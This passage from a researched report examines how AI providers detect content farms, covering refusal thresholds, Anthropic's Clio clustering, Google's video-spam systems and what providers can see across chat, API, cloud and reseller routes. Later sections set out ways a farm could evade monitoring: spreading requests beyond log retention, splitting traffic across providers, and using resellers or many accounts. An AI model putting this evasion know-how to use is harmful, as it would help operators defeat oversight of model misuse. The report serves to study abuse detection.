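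The figure of 20 is a value judgement, and it is harder to make than the equivalent judgement in medicine. A patient receives both the benefit and the harm of a treatment, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how that patient weighs them. When a provider suspends an account, a mistake harms an honest user, while catching a farm benefits strangers who search the web, and the provider experiences little of either effect.

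The provider can also miscount its own losses. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. If the provider counts the fees it loses by suspending a retailer, it must also count the fees it loses by suspending a content farm, since farms pay too.

A more serious problem with the simple formula is that it assumes acting against a farm prevents all the harm. That is doubtful when the action is asking a question, because the operator can lie. The medical version avoids this by defining B as the difference that treatment makes. For a content farm, C_miss should likewise be only the harm that the action would prevent. If asking a question prevents half the harm, the threshold for asking rises from 9% to about 17%, and if it prevents a tenth, the threshold rises to 50%.

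The provider has three sensible responses when a question is a small burden but only partly effective, and a suspension is fully effective but very harmful if wrongful. On the figures above, and with a question that stops half the harm, it should leave an account alone when p is below about 17%, ask when p is between 17% and roughly 97.5%, and suspend above that. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the same three zones in medicine, where doctors do nothing, test further or treat. The middle zone is very wide here because a wrongful suspension does so much harm. The answer to a question can also provide new evidence that raises or lowers p, such as when a retailer points to its shop.

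Another option is to wait for more requests before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that when few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. For content farms, waiting helps only if later requests are likely to contain something new, and a tenth copy of the template usually adds nothing.

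The 95% threshold also limits automatic suspension. To suspend every account it flags, the provider would need at least 20 correct flags for each wrong one. With 4,500 farms caught, it could wrongly flag at most 225 of its 995,000 honest accounts, a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,400. The better of the two checks in the table wrongly flags more than four times that many.

### When the farm can use another model

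Refusing a farm prevents less harm if the operator can get the same article from another company's model. Suppose nine out of ten refused farms would do so. Only a tenth of C_miss then depends on the provider's decision, and if a wrongful suspension is still weighted at 20 times the original C_miss, the threshold for suspending rises from 95% to 99.5%.

But honest users can switch assistants too. If one wrongly refuses to write about kettles, the shop owner can ask another a minute later, so the mistake does less harm. When switching reduces the harm from wrongly refusing and from wrongly agreeing in the same proportion, the threshold for refusing doesn't change. The availability of other assistants therefore has little bearing on whether to refuse a single article. It matters more for suspensions, because an honest retailer may have built its software around one provider, while a farm operator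 may expect to lose accounts and keep others ready. In the copying campaigns, Anthropic found that a new account replaced each one it banned.

One objection is that this reasoning excuses every provider. Suppose ten providers each serve the farm because the other nine would. Each is correct that refusing alone would change nothing, but the farm gets its articles even though the ten could have stopped it by all refusing.

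That excuse holds only while other providers would serve the farm. If nine of ten providers refused, the tenth could no longer argue that the farm would go elsewhere. The argument therefore weakens the case for burdensome measures that one provider takes alone, but not the case for joint measures. Anthropic, for instance, shares technical indicators of copying campaigns with other laboratories and cloud companies. Providers could likewise share lists of accounts linked to content farms, but if one provider misjudged an honest agency, all of them might shut it out. A shared list also would not affect a farm that runs a model on its own computers.

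Anthropic uses an argument of this type to justify building a technology it considers dangerous. It says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it would rather have developers who care about safety among those building it. This argument claims that the substitute would be worse, which goes further than saying that refusal is futile. A provider that serves a content farm can seldom claim that, because the next model would write much the same kettle article.

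The argument also works only where refusing has a downside to weigh against the harm. Suppose someone asks for forty reviews by invented buyers of a kettle. Hardly any honest person would send that request, so p is close to 1 and C_wrong is close to zero, and even a small chance of preventing harm is enough to justify a refusal. Many people would add that writing the reviews is wrong even if someone else would have written them. The formula has no term for that objection. It doesn't need one for an accurate article about descaling a kettle, because nothing in the article is false and the case for refusing it rests entirely on the harm that a refusal would prevent.

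## Systems that find spam by grouping accounts

Anthropic and Google have each described a system that looks for abuse across groups of accounts instead of judging messages or videos one at a time. Anthropic's system, Clio, groups conversations with Claude, and in 2024 the company used it to find a network of accounts asking for search keywords. Google's system groups channels on a video platform. Neither company built its system specifically for content farms, but both were dealing with material that looks harmless when each piece is viewed alone.

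### How Clio groups conversations

Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* explains that before Clio, Anthropic had identified words spammers often use and trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise likely spam. Both methods depend on somebody knowing in advance what spam looks like. Clio instead starts from the conversations and shows analysts what people are asking for, including things nobody thought to look for.

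Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of it, such as "asks for search keywords about kettles". Clio also records simpler facts, such as the language and the number of turns.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
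3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of a set number of centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A model reads a sample of the conversations in each group and writes a title and a description.
5. Clio arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy and draws them on a map that analysts can explore.

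When an analyst finds a suspicious group, a few authorised members of Anthropic's trust and safety team read the conversations in it. The company does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

To illustrate the map, Tamkin and colleagues imagine an analyst who zooms into the writing section, notices a large group called "Formulaic content generation for SEO", and flags it as a possible violation. That title would fit a content farm and an agency's product blurbs equally well, so staff would still have to read the conversations to tell which it is.

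Clio normally discards any group that comes from only a few accounts. This protects privacy but would also hide a content farm that sent everything from one account. Safety runs, which cover consumer accounts and some API traffic, drop this rule, and the staff who use them can trace a group back to its accounts.

To test how well Clio sorts chats by topic, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages from a known set of topics. Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. The test doesn't measure how often Clio finds spam, or how often a group that looks like spam is spam. Real conversations may also be harder to sort than artificial ones, because people change the subject halfway through.

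A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a provider could sort a million conversations for less than $500. Having people read the suspicious ones afterwards would probably cost more.

### The search-keyword network

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a summary that the company published alongside the paper, reports that the network was discovered in late September 2024. The Clio system had grouped together a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. The accounts were automated and their prompts had a similar structure, but none of the conversations broke the usage policy.

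On Clio's map, popular uses connect to one another, while unusual ones can sit apart as islands. Platformer reports that one such island consisted of accounts that did almost nothing except ask for SEO text. Trust and safety staff investigated the accounts, decided they were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them all.

Miles McCain, who worked on Clio, told Platformer that there is nothing wrong with generating keywords for your own blog. He said it becomes a problem when somebody does it "across tons of accounts, abusively, for free". On this reasoning, the offence was how the operators used their accounts, and Anthropic did not need to establish that the keywords ended up on bad pages. In its description of the case, Anthropic did not say how many accounts were involved, name any websites or explain what happened to the keywords.

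The case is therefore strong evidence of bulk production but much weaker evidence of an attempt to manipulate rankings. The subject of the requests alone doesn't establish that the output was spam, though Anthropic calls it that and may well be right.

Another network in the same paper supports this reading. Many accounts had used an identical, complex prompt to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play, which did break the policy. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic does not usually remove an account for a single violation of this sort, but removed these because they were coordinated.

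### Matching by meaning

An older way to find related accounts is string matching, which looks for identical runs of characters. It works well when an operator pastes the same prompt into every account. But consider these two requests:

- "Give me 30 keywords for a page on kettle descaling."
- "What do people type into Google when limescale has built up in their kettle?"

The two requests share almost no wording, so a string-matching tool would probably treat them as unrelated. Clio would summarise both as something like "asks for search keywords about descaling a kettle", and their embeddings would be close together. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the abusive networks they found used formats that simpler string matching would have missed.

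Matching by meaning also brings in more innocent people. A shop owner, a blogger and a farm operator who all want keywords about kettles will be grouped together, so something else has to separate them. In the 2024 case it was apparently the behaviour of the accounts, which were automated and used Claude for hardly anything else. A blogger may well also ask for something unrelated, such as a soup recipe.

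String matching is still useful because a summary omits the exact wording. Two strangers may want keywords on the same subject, but they are unlikely to send the same 200-word prompt with only the product's name changed, unless they copied it from the same place. A shared template is therefore better evidence of a common source than a shared topic. A provider would want to group accounts by the meaning of their requests, then compare the wording to check which accounts belong together.

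### When there is only one account

The 2024 case is good evidence that a provider can find linked accounts, but not that it can tell a content farm from an agency when each has a single paid account. If the operator of the keyword network had paid for one account and sent every request through it, there would have been no linked accounts to find and no abuse of a free service. The account would have looked much like an agency's, with a narrow range of tasks, a repeated structure and a steady volume.

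Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot definitively determine what a user intends, and that it analyses conversations but not what people do with the results. They add that it can't prove a pattern is absent, so finding no suspicious clusters would not mean that no content farms were using Claude.

They also warn that automatic bans based on groups could catch innocent users. A provider that misjudges a group harms everyone in it at once, rather than one user at a time. If reviewers mistook a marketing firm's twelve employees for a spam network, the whole firm would lose access on the same day, and its staff could not keep working by borrowing a colleague's account.

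### Later cases from Anthropic and OpenAI

The keyword network appears to be the first case of its kind that an AI provider made public. Anthropic continued to use Clio, and in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) it credits Clio with helping to find several banned accounts, along with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation (summarising many interactions, then summarising the summaries). Those cases involved political influence, security-camera passwords, recruitment fraud and malware.

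Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to weapons development, between December 2025 and August 2026. Commercial SEO spam is not included, but Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so we can't infer much from this about how common such spam is. However, three of the political operations in the report worked a lot like content farms.

The closest case was LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that used one Claude account to run about 70 invented news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, under the names of journalists who did not exist. Some articles were original and others were slanted rewrites of real journalism. In its prompts, the agency specified a fixed format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the same site. The articles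 were meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

Grouping accounts could not have exposed this operation because it used only one account. Anthropic came across it while investigating influence operations and found the decisive evidence on the public web. The agency had registered the sites' domains within ten weeks and hosted them all on shared infrastructure. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

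The prompts alone would have been much less conclusive, because any publisher's software might specify fixed formats, character limits and internal links. The invented bylines were better evidence, but a provider would have to check whether the named writers existed. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have investigated 70 sites on a non-political subject, such as kettles, as thoroughly, since it was looking for political manipulation, not search spam.

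The case also makes it harder to distinguish farms from agencies, because here an agency was running the farm. Anthropic says that in two of its cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran an influence operation alongside ordinary commercial work. A provider that checked such a firm could find real clients and honest campaigns, but these would not show that everything on the account was honest.

One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news for livestreams. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches, or between three and four per account on average. A volume limit low enough to catch an account that sent four batches would also have caught a great many ordinary users, so the scale became visible only when Anthropic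 grouped the 29 accounts.

The purpose was easy to establish in this case because the operator had named the program "fake_news_3.py" and had written that "no one knows the news is fake". Few content farms are likely to state their purpose so openly.

The third operation, in Kenya, produced political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. The same person used an identical template to promote retail brands. A provider that had seen only the brand work might have taken it for ordinary marketing. Anthropic's investigation began with a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. Either company's records might not have been enough on their own.

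OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which the company compared a model's output with what later appeared online. OpenAI reports banning a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. It calls the operation a content farm, though in a looser sense than the one used here, since the accounts supplied political comments for social media and did not fill websites to attract search traffic. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different X accounts, with view counts ranging from 57 to more than 150,000.

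A provider could use this comparison to study a single account. It might find that one customer's articles have appeared on 70 supposedly independent sites, which it could not learn by counting requests. But matching depends on the text being published more or less unchanged. It would also find an honest agency's articles on 30 clients' sites, and somebody would then have to work out whether those sites were hiding a common owner.

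### Google's system for video spam

A company that hosts the published material can see more. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a Google system that targets mass-produced AI video from groups of commonly controlled channels on a large video platform. The paper doesn't name the platform, and Google has not confirmed that it is YouTube, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months*.

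The system first groups related accounts using records of how and when they act, including data associated with AI generation and patterns in how they use the platform's software interface. Google does not disclose the exact signals, but existing methods for linking accounts use shared internet addresses and device identifiers. Each resulting cluster is probably controlled by one person or one script.

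A second stage examines what the channels publish. One model condenses the videos' frames, sound and transcripts into a short text summary. It looks for repetitive, templated stories and for repeated terms in titles and descriptions. It also considers how fast a channel publishes and how many seconds pass before its first upload. A channel that starts publishing almost at once and keeps up a pace no person could manage is probably automated.

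A language model then reads the summary and scores the channel. Google adapts this model to new kinds of spam by training a small set of additional parameters, a technique called LoRA, and by automatically searching for better instructions. Both methods are faster than retraining the entire model. The system acts on channels with very high scores without human review, approves those with very low scores, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

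Only clusters that look suspicious at both stages become targets. The paper presents this partly as a way to save computing power, since judging a group takes less computation per decision than scanning every video. It should also improve accuracy, because it raises the base rate of spam among the channels the content model checks. Suppose the content model catches 83% of spam channels and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 0.5% of all channels are spam, only about 29% of its flags will be correct. If it is applied only to channels in suspicious clusters, and 30% of those are spam, about 97% will be correct.

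Only the 83% comes from the paper. The calculation likely overstates the share of correct flags, because honest channels in a suspicious cluster are probably harder to judge than honest channels in general. For example, a media company with eight channels and a publishing schedule will look more like spam than a person who posts home videos. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the honest channels in these clusters, the share of correct flags would fall to 78%.

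### How accurate Google's system is

Mathur and colleagues report results for the content model alone and label them training results. Precision is the share of the model's decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant channels that it finds.

| Type of video | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Act against | 95% | 83% |
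| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| AI-made sexual content | Act against | 95% | 68% |
| AI-made sexual content | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approve | 72% | 95% |

The paper also reports a precision of 92% to 95% for automatic enforcement. Google deliberately set the thresholds high, letting more spam through so that fewer legitimate creators would be harmed. At 68% recall, the model leaves nearly a third of violating channels to human reviewers or misses them altogether.

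If a wrongful suspension does 20 times as much harm as a missed farm, automatic suspension needs at least 20 correct decisions for each wrong one. A precision of 95% gives only 19, and 92% gives only 11.5. The content model alone would fall below that standard, though requiring a channel to also belong to a suspicious cluster should remove some of its errors.

The paper reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Mathur and colleagues don't explain who could overturn a decision or how. If the figure counts successful appeals, it leaves out honest owners who never appealed and those whose appeals wrongly failed. The low rate could therefore mean that the cluster requirement removes most of the content model's mistakes, or that many mistakes go uncorrected.

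Google's publication pages have two different abstracts for work with this title. In the first, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system "deployed at a major Online Video Platform" that terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. If fewer than 1% of those terminations were overturned, fewer than 1,300 channels were reinstated.

In the second, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe identifying and triaging clusters but do not mention terminating them. They evaluated the system on 16,250 candidate channels a week and report a false positive rate below 0.05%, which would mean at most about eight wrongly flagged channels a week even if every candidate were honest. They also report that the system routed 74% of cases automatically.

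The abstracts also differ on how much work the system saves. The first gives about 83 hours of human review without naming a period, and the second gives more than 1,100 hours a week. The full paper refers to "test data" and contains neither the cluster counts nor the 0.05%. The numbers may come from different stages of the project. Until Google explains how they fit together, the best-supported figures are the content model's precision and recall. The figure of 130,000 channels is supported by only one abstract.

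If the counts are right, the clusters were surprisingly small, averaging 2.6 channels each (130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters). Some may have been very large, but then most of the others must have had only two or three channels. Many honest people run that many, perhaps one for each language or hobby. Mathur and colleagues argue that the cluster requirement protects individual creators who are experimenting with AI tools, and it probably does protect those with one channel. Outlook Respawn raises the concern that it could harm legitimate creators and media companies with several.

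The definition of a target could make this worse. The paper describes clusters in which "a certain percentage of channels" show signs of synthetic production, but does not give the percentage. If the system terminates a whole cluster once enough of its channels qualify, somebody could lose a hand-made channel because they also own an automated one. That may be reasonable when the owner is a spammer, but the evidence against a cluster does not always apply to every channel in it.

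### An automated investigator

Google has also described a system, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), that takes over more of the human reviewer's job. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues explain that they built it because the signals that link accounts miss some networks, and because a network's videos may differ too much for duplicate-detection software to group them.

SAFE starts with a suspected cluster of channels and divides the investigation among several AI agents. One studies the connections between the channels, and another studies their content. A third examines behaviour, looking for shared devices and networks, bursts of publishing and synchronised uploads. It might report that every channel uses the same version of an operating system and uploads within the same five seconds. A root agent checks and combines their findings, then decides whether the cluster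 is a coordinated attack or ordinary activity.

The content agent looks for violations of existing rules and for material that breaks the "spirit" of a policy. This could help Google respond to new kinds of spam before it has written a rule about them. But a creator could follow every published rule and still attract suspicion, so human review matters more for these findings than for clear violations.

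An investigator's written evidence has an advantage over a classifier's score because a reviewer can check specific claims, such as the one about the five seconds. But the paper by Jalali, Wang and colleagues (2026) contains no results. They plan to measure how often SAFE agrees with human analysts, how many new trends it finds and how much time it saves. They say in the abstract that early deployment has shortened investigations, but they give no figure.

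Meta's agent for hijacked advertising accounts tended to mistake honest agencies for hijacked accounts, which is a reason for caution here. SAFE may do better, but agreement with human analysts would not fully establish that, because the analysts might make the same mistake.

### From video to text

Google's paper attracted attention among SEO specialists. Search Engine Journal speculated that the paper's techniques could show roughly how Google might deal with web spam, and that such a system could conceivably be in use. An AI provider trying to find content farms would be in a different position from a search engine, and only some of the method would help it.

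The first stage transfers well to AI providers, since Anthropic's cases show that a provider can connect accounts on its own service. Looking for related accounts before judging content would also help, as it does on a video platform, because farms should be more common among linked accounts than among accounts in general.

Upload pacing transfers less well to AI providers. On a video platform, a pace that no person could manage suggests automation, which is unusual enough there to be informative. An AI provider's API is meant for automated use, so a fast pace is less informative.

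Signs of synthetic production don't help an AI provider identify content farms, because everything its model returns is AI-written, for farms and honest customers alike. The signs therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1. They do help a video platform, because many of its channels publish material that people made.

Google's content model also has an easier task, because some of the categories it detects, such as sexual content and gore, can break a platform's rules whoever publishes them. A single video can therefore be evidence of a violation, and the cluster shows the scale. An accurate article about descaling a kettle breaks no rule, so a second stage for text would need to detect signs of deception instead.

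Finally, a video platform can see what each channel published, when, and which other channels published something similar, and a search engine can see much the same for web pages. The AI provider sees the text before publication and usually doesn't know where it will go. Anthropic could connect the French agency's 70 sites by their hosting and publishing times, but only because it had searched for them on the web. To do the same for a kettle article, a provider would first have to find out which site had published it.

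## What is visible in chat, through the API and through resellers

An operator who wants 10,000 articles can type requests into a chat window, connect a script to the API, rent the same model from a cloud company, or subscribe to a writing tool that sends requests to the model. The route determines who could notice the content farm. In the table, "upstream" means the model's provider and any cloud company that runs the model, but not the writing tool.

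| Route | What the model sees | What the provider sees | What nobody upstream sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | The conversation, including answers to its questions | The account's chats, their number and their timing | Where the text ends up |
| Paid chat | The same | The same, plus billing details | Where the text ends up |
| Agent that runs a whole task | The files, steps and websites it works with | The session, as far as the provider stores it | Work outside the session |
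| Provider's own API | One call and its system prompt | The number, timing and cost of all calls; their text for a limited time or not at all | Who uses the customer's product, and where the text ends up |
| API through a cloud company | One call and its system prompt | Often nothing, because the cloud company handles the traffic | The same as for the provider's own API |
| Third-party writing tool | The tool's instructions and the user's topic | One combined stream, divided by user only if the tool sends identifiers | Users' payment details and most links between their accounts |
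| Downloaded open-weight model | The prompt | Nothing | Everything |

A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually unchanged, that a developer sends with each call. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. A farm that runs its own copy sends no requests to a provider, so others can recognise it only from the pages it publishes.

### What each signal is worth

A provider can always count requests, because it has to bill or ration them. It is unusual for one person to ask for 300 articles in a day in a chat window, but a large retailer could make 300 API calls in a slow morning.

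In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of its API was automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the share was about 50%. If all farm requests are automated and these shares roughly describe honest requests, learning that a chat request is automated doubles the odds that it came from a farm (1 ÷ 0.5), but learning the same about an API request multiplies the odds by only 1.3 (1 ÷ 0.77). Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use had risen slightly on both services by February, so the 77% may now be a little lower.

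The September study also found that writing and education made up a larger share of use on Claude.ai, while coding and office work made up a larger share on the API. These shares don't show how much of the writing was for content farms. In its January study, Anthropic (2026) classified purpose only as personal, educational or work, so a kettle description written for a shop and one written for a content farm would both count as work.

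Timing is also more informative in chat than on the API, where honest companies schedule jobs overnight. In its June study of chat and its agent app, Cowork, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for less marketing copy and other office work. A chat account that requests marketing copy at the same pace all weekend therefore stands out a little, though it may belong to a freelancer with a Monday deadline. The model usually has no access to this timing, because nothing in a call shows when the previous one arrived.

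Near-identical prompts are common on the API because software fills in templates. To find them, a provider needs the text or something derived from it. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes how Google may convert logged prompts into anonymised "shingles" and analyse usage patterns. Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words, so two prompts that share most of their shingles are near copies. This method could find a farm's template quickly, but Google describes it for only one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive".

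A batch job makes requests even easier to compare. The customer uploads a file of requests and collects the answers later, so the provider receives all of the farm's requests in the file at once, although the model answers each one without seeing the others. But honest customers, including retailers, also use batch jobs for large amounts of similar work.

The system prompt is the closest thing to a stated purpose. A shop's might read, "You write product descriptions for an online kitchenware shop. Use 120 words and only the specifications supplied." That would explain many similar calls, and the model can take it into account because it comes with every call. Anyone can write such a prompt, but the provider can compare it with what the calls request. If half of them ask for articles about mortgages, the description is probably false. A system prompt can also reveal deception in a single call,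 for instance if it tells the model to write about a kettle as a mother of two who has owned it for a year.

Payment and identity checks help establish who is behind an account, though free chat accounts have no payment card on file. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to require users to register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. These checks don't show what the text is for, however. The French agency that ran 70 invented news sites through one Claude account would presumably have passed an identity check.

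### Asking what the text is for

If a farm sends 10,000 API calls, the provider can examine them together, but the model processes each one separately. A chat user sends far fewer requests, so the provider has less to count, but the model can reply with a question about what the article is for.

A chat user can answer the question in a few seconds. The answer may be a lie, but it still gives the model information it can use. A shop owner, for example, can mention the customers who bring back kettles full of limescale, which helps the model write a better article. A false answer may also not fit the user's next request.

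On the API, there may be nobody to answer a question from the model. A retailer's software expects a product description and may save whatever comes back, so a shopper could open the page for a kettle and read "Could you tell me more about your business?" If the model asked this in every call, it would spoil all 5,000 of an honest retailer's pages. The provider can instead send one email to the account holder. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists contacting a developer to understand the use case among the company's possible responses, along with temporary limits and suspension.

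It therefore makes more sense for the model to ask about purpose in chat and for the provider to look for scale in the API. A farm trying to avoid both would use the API for its articles and keep the volume on each account ordinary.

### How long the text lasts

A provider can count requests for as long as it keeps usage records, but it can compare prompts only while it has them. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Google keeps them for 55 days on the Gemini API.

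Anthropic's rules are less clear because two of its documents differ. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* says it keeps no conversation content by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days of retention. A content farm hardly needs the most capable models for an article about descaling a kettle, and on either account Anthropic normally keeps text from its other Claude models for at most 30 days.

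With these retention periods, an operator who works more slowly leaves less in the log at any one time. If a farm orders 9,000 articles in a month, a 30-day log will hold all of them. If it spreads the same work over 300 days, a 30-day log never holds more than about 900 articles, and a 55-day log about 1,650. The usage records would still show all 9,000 requests, but not that they shared a template.

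Short retention also makes it harder to match a model's output with published pages, which OpenAI did with the Rybar network's posts. A search engine may take months to act against a farm. Google reduced traffic to Williams-Cook's test site after about four months. By then, a log kept for the ordinary 30 or 55 days would no longer have contained the articles.

Text that triggers a safety system can be kept longer. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and its classifiers' scores for up to seven. But the published descriptions of API monitoring mostly concern harms other than content farming. Google's examples are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Microsoft scores patterns of use on Azure, its cloud service, partly by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, so ten thousand harmless articles would add nothing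 to that part of the score.

Providers may have spam checks that they do not describe, and Anthropic clearly looked for spam in 2024, when Clio exposed the keyword network. Clio is the system best suited to finding a content farm, but its safety runs cover only some API traffic, so they may miss a farm that uses the API.

### Contracts that leave no text

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic grant these contracts only to customers they approve. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic also excludes Claude's free and paid consumer plans.

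OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. The provider, much like the model, can therefore examine one article as it passes through but cannot later compare it with the previous 9,000.

Some evidence survives. OpenAI's documentation separates customers' content from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing records, so the number of requests should remain visible. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. If one of these classifiers looked for templated SEO copy, Anthropic could total the results for each account without keeping the articles. This would measure bulk production, though a retailer's product blurbs might score as highly as a content farm's articles.

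Zero-retention agreements do not cover batch jobs. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes it. Under Anthropic's older zero-retention arrangement, a customer can still submit a batch, but Anthropic stores it for 29 days. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic does not accept new batches. A content farm with a zero-retention contract would have to send its requests individually to leave no text behind.

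In 2026, the two companies disagreed about how to monitor these customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to require 30 days of data retention for businesses using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a way to keep zero retention. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic explained that it required retention because misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and discarding it immediately is not enough.

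OpenAI and Anthropic both now have systems that look for patterns while the customer controls the stored text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated checks to compare related interactions. The checks send OpenAI only a limited signal, such as the category and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards examine a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

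Either method could in principle find 9,000 articles written from one template. But Anthropic says its system looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Sending the warnings to the customer also works only if the customer is not the one misusing the model. It would help a bank whose employee's login had been stolen, but a farm operator already knows that his account is producing a lot of articles.

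A small farm would probably struggle to get a zero-retention contract. An established writing tool might get one, and its subscribers could include farms. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, so much of the work of finding farms falls to the tool.

### When a cloud company runs the model

A customer can also use Claude or GPT through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the company that trained the model may then never see the requests. Microsoft says that prompts and answers from the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure are not available to OpenAI. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes the same commitment in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for text it retains on Bedrock, its service for running models.

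How much text the cloud company keeps depends on the model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, apart from a temporary exemption for some customers. It lists no such storage for other Claude models, so a farm using one of those would apparently leave no text for anybody to compare. On Google Cloud, Google saves prompts to its own ordinary models only after a classifier finds something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default.

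Customers can buy Claude through Amazon in two ways. AWS handles the data on Bedrock, while Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, under the same retention rules as its own API. Google Cloud also offers some versions of Claude that Google manages and others that Anthropic manages. The published rules for Fable 5 on Google Cloud are harder to reconcile. Google tells customers that they must share the retained text with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the text stays in the cloud company's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the text there.

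A model's developer might receive summary information even without the text. AWS says in one version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may share classifier metrics with the companies whose models it hosts, though the European version doesn't include this statement. Such metrics could show that harmful content was increasing, but would be of little use against a farm whose articles look harmless.

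An operator could therefore order half its articles from OpenAI directly and half through Azure. The same model would write them all, but each company would see only the half it handled. Microsoft would have to find the pattern in the Azure half. Its monitoring is designed to look for "recurring content and/or behaviors" that may break its rules, but customers can apply to turn off storage and human review, which Microsoft warns may make detection less accurate.

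### Resellers and end-user identifiers

A writing tool makes content farms harder for the provider to recognise because it merges many customers into one stream. Suppose a tool has 2,000 users who together send 100,000 requests a day, and one of them is a farm that sends 10,000. The provider sees a single large account, so it can't identify the farm by volume. It can't use similarity between requests either, because the tool puts every user's topic into its own template, which makes a florist's requests look like the farm's.

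The company running the tool can separate them easily. It can see that the other 1,999 users average 45 requests a day. If its product includes the relevant features, it can also see which sites users connect and whether they edit their drafts. Records of this kind later became evidence in a US legal case against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

Providers let resellers pass on part of this information. OpenAI's version is a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that the developer attaches to every request. Ideally, the developer creates it by hashing an email address or internal user number. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string, and the string is difficult to reverse. OpenAI can then count requests per user without learning who the user is. In the example, one code would account for 10,000 requests a day.

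Anthropic's version is the user profile, which a platform creates for a customer and then names in its requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* distinguishes two kinds. An "application" profile represents an individual user of the platform's product, while a "passthrough" profile represents a company to which the platform resells Claude. The platform can add details such as the customer's country, a hashed email address and the date the customer joined. The date could help identify a farm, since 200 accounts that joined in the same week look more suspicious than 200 that joined over three years.

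Both systems have large gaps. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. The details in Anthropic's profiles are also optional, and *User Profiles* notes that Anthropic doesn't verify what the platform enters. A farm can also sign up to the tool 200 times under different email addresses. Each account would send 50 requests a day, barely more than the average of 45. The provider would see what look like 200 ordinary users, though the tool's operator might notice that they all pay with the same card.

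A provider also cannot reliably follow a farm from one tool to another, because two tools that hash their own internal user numbers will produce different codes for the same person. Longer chains of resellers lose more information. If a gateway resells Claude to a writing tool, a passthrough profile identifies the tool but does not separate its traffic by subscriber.

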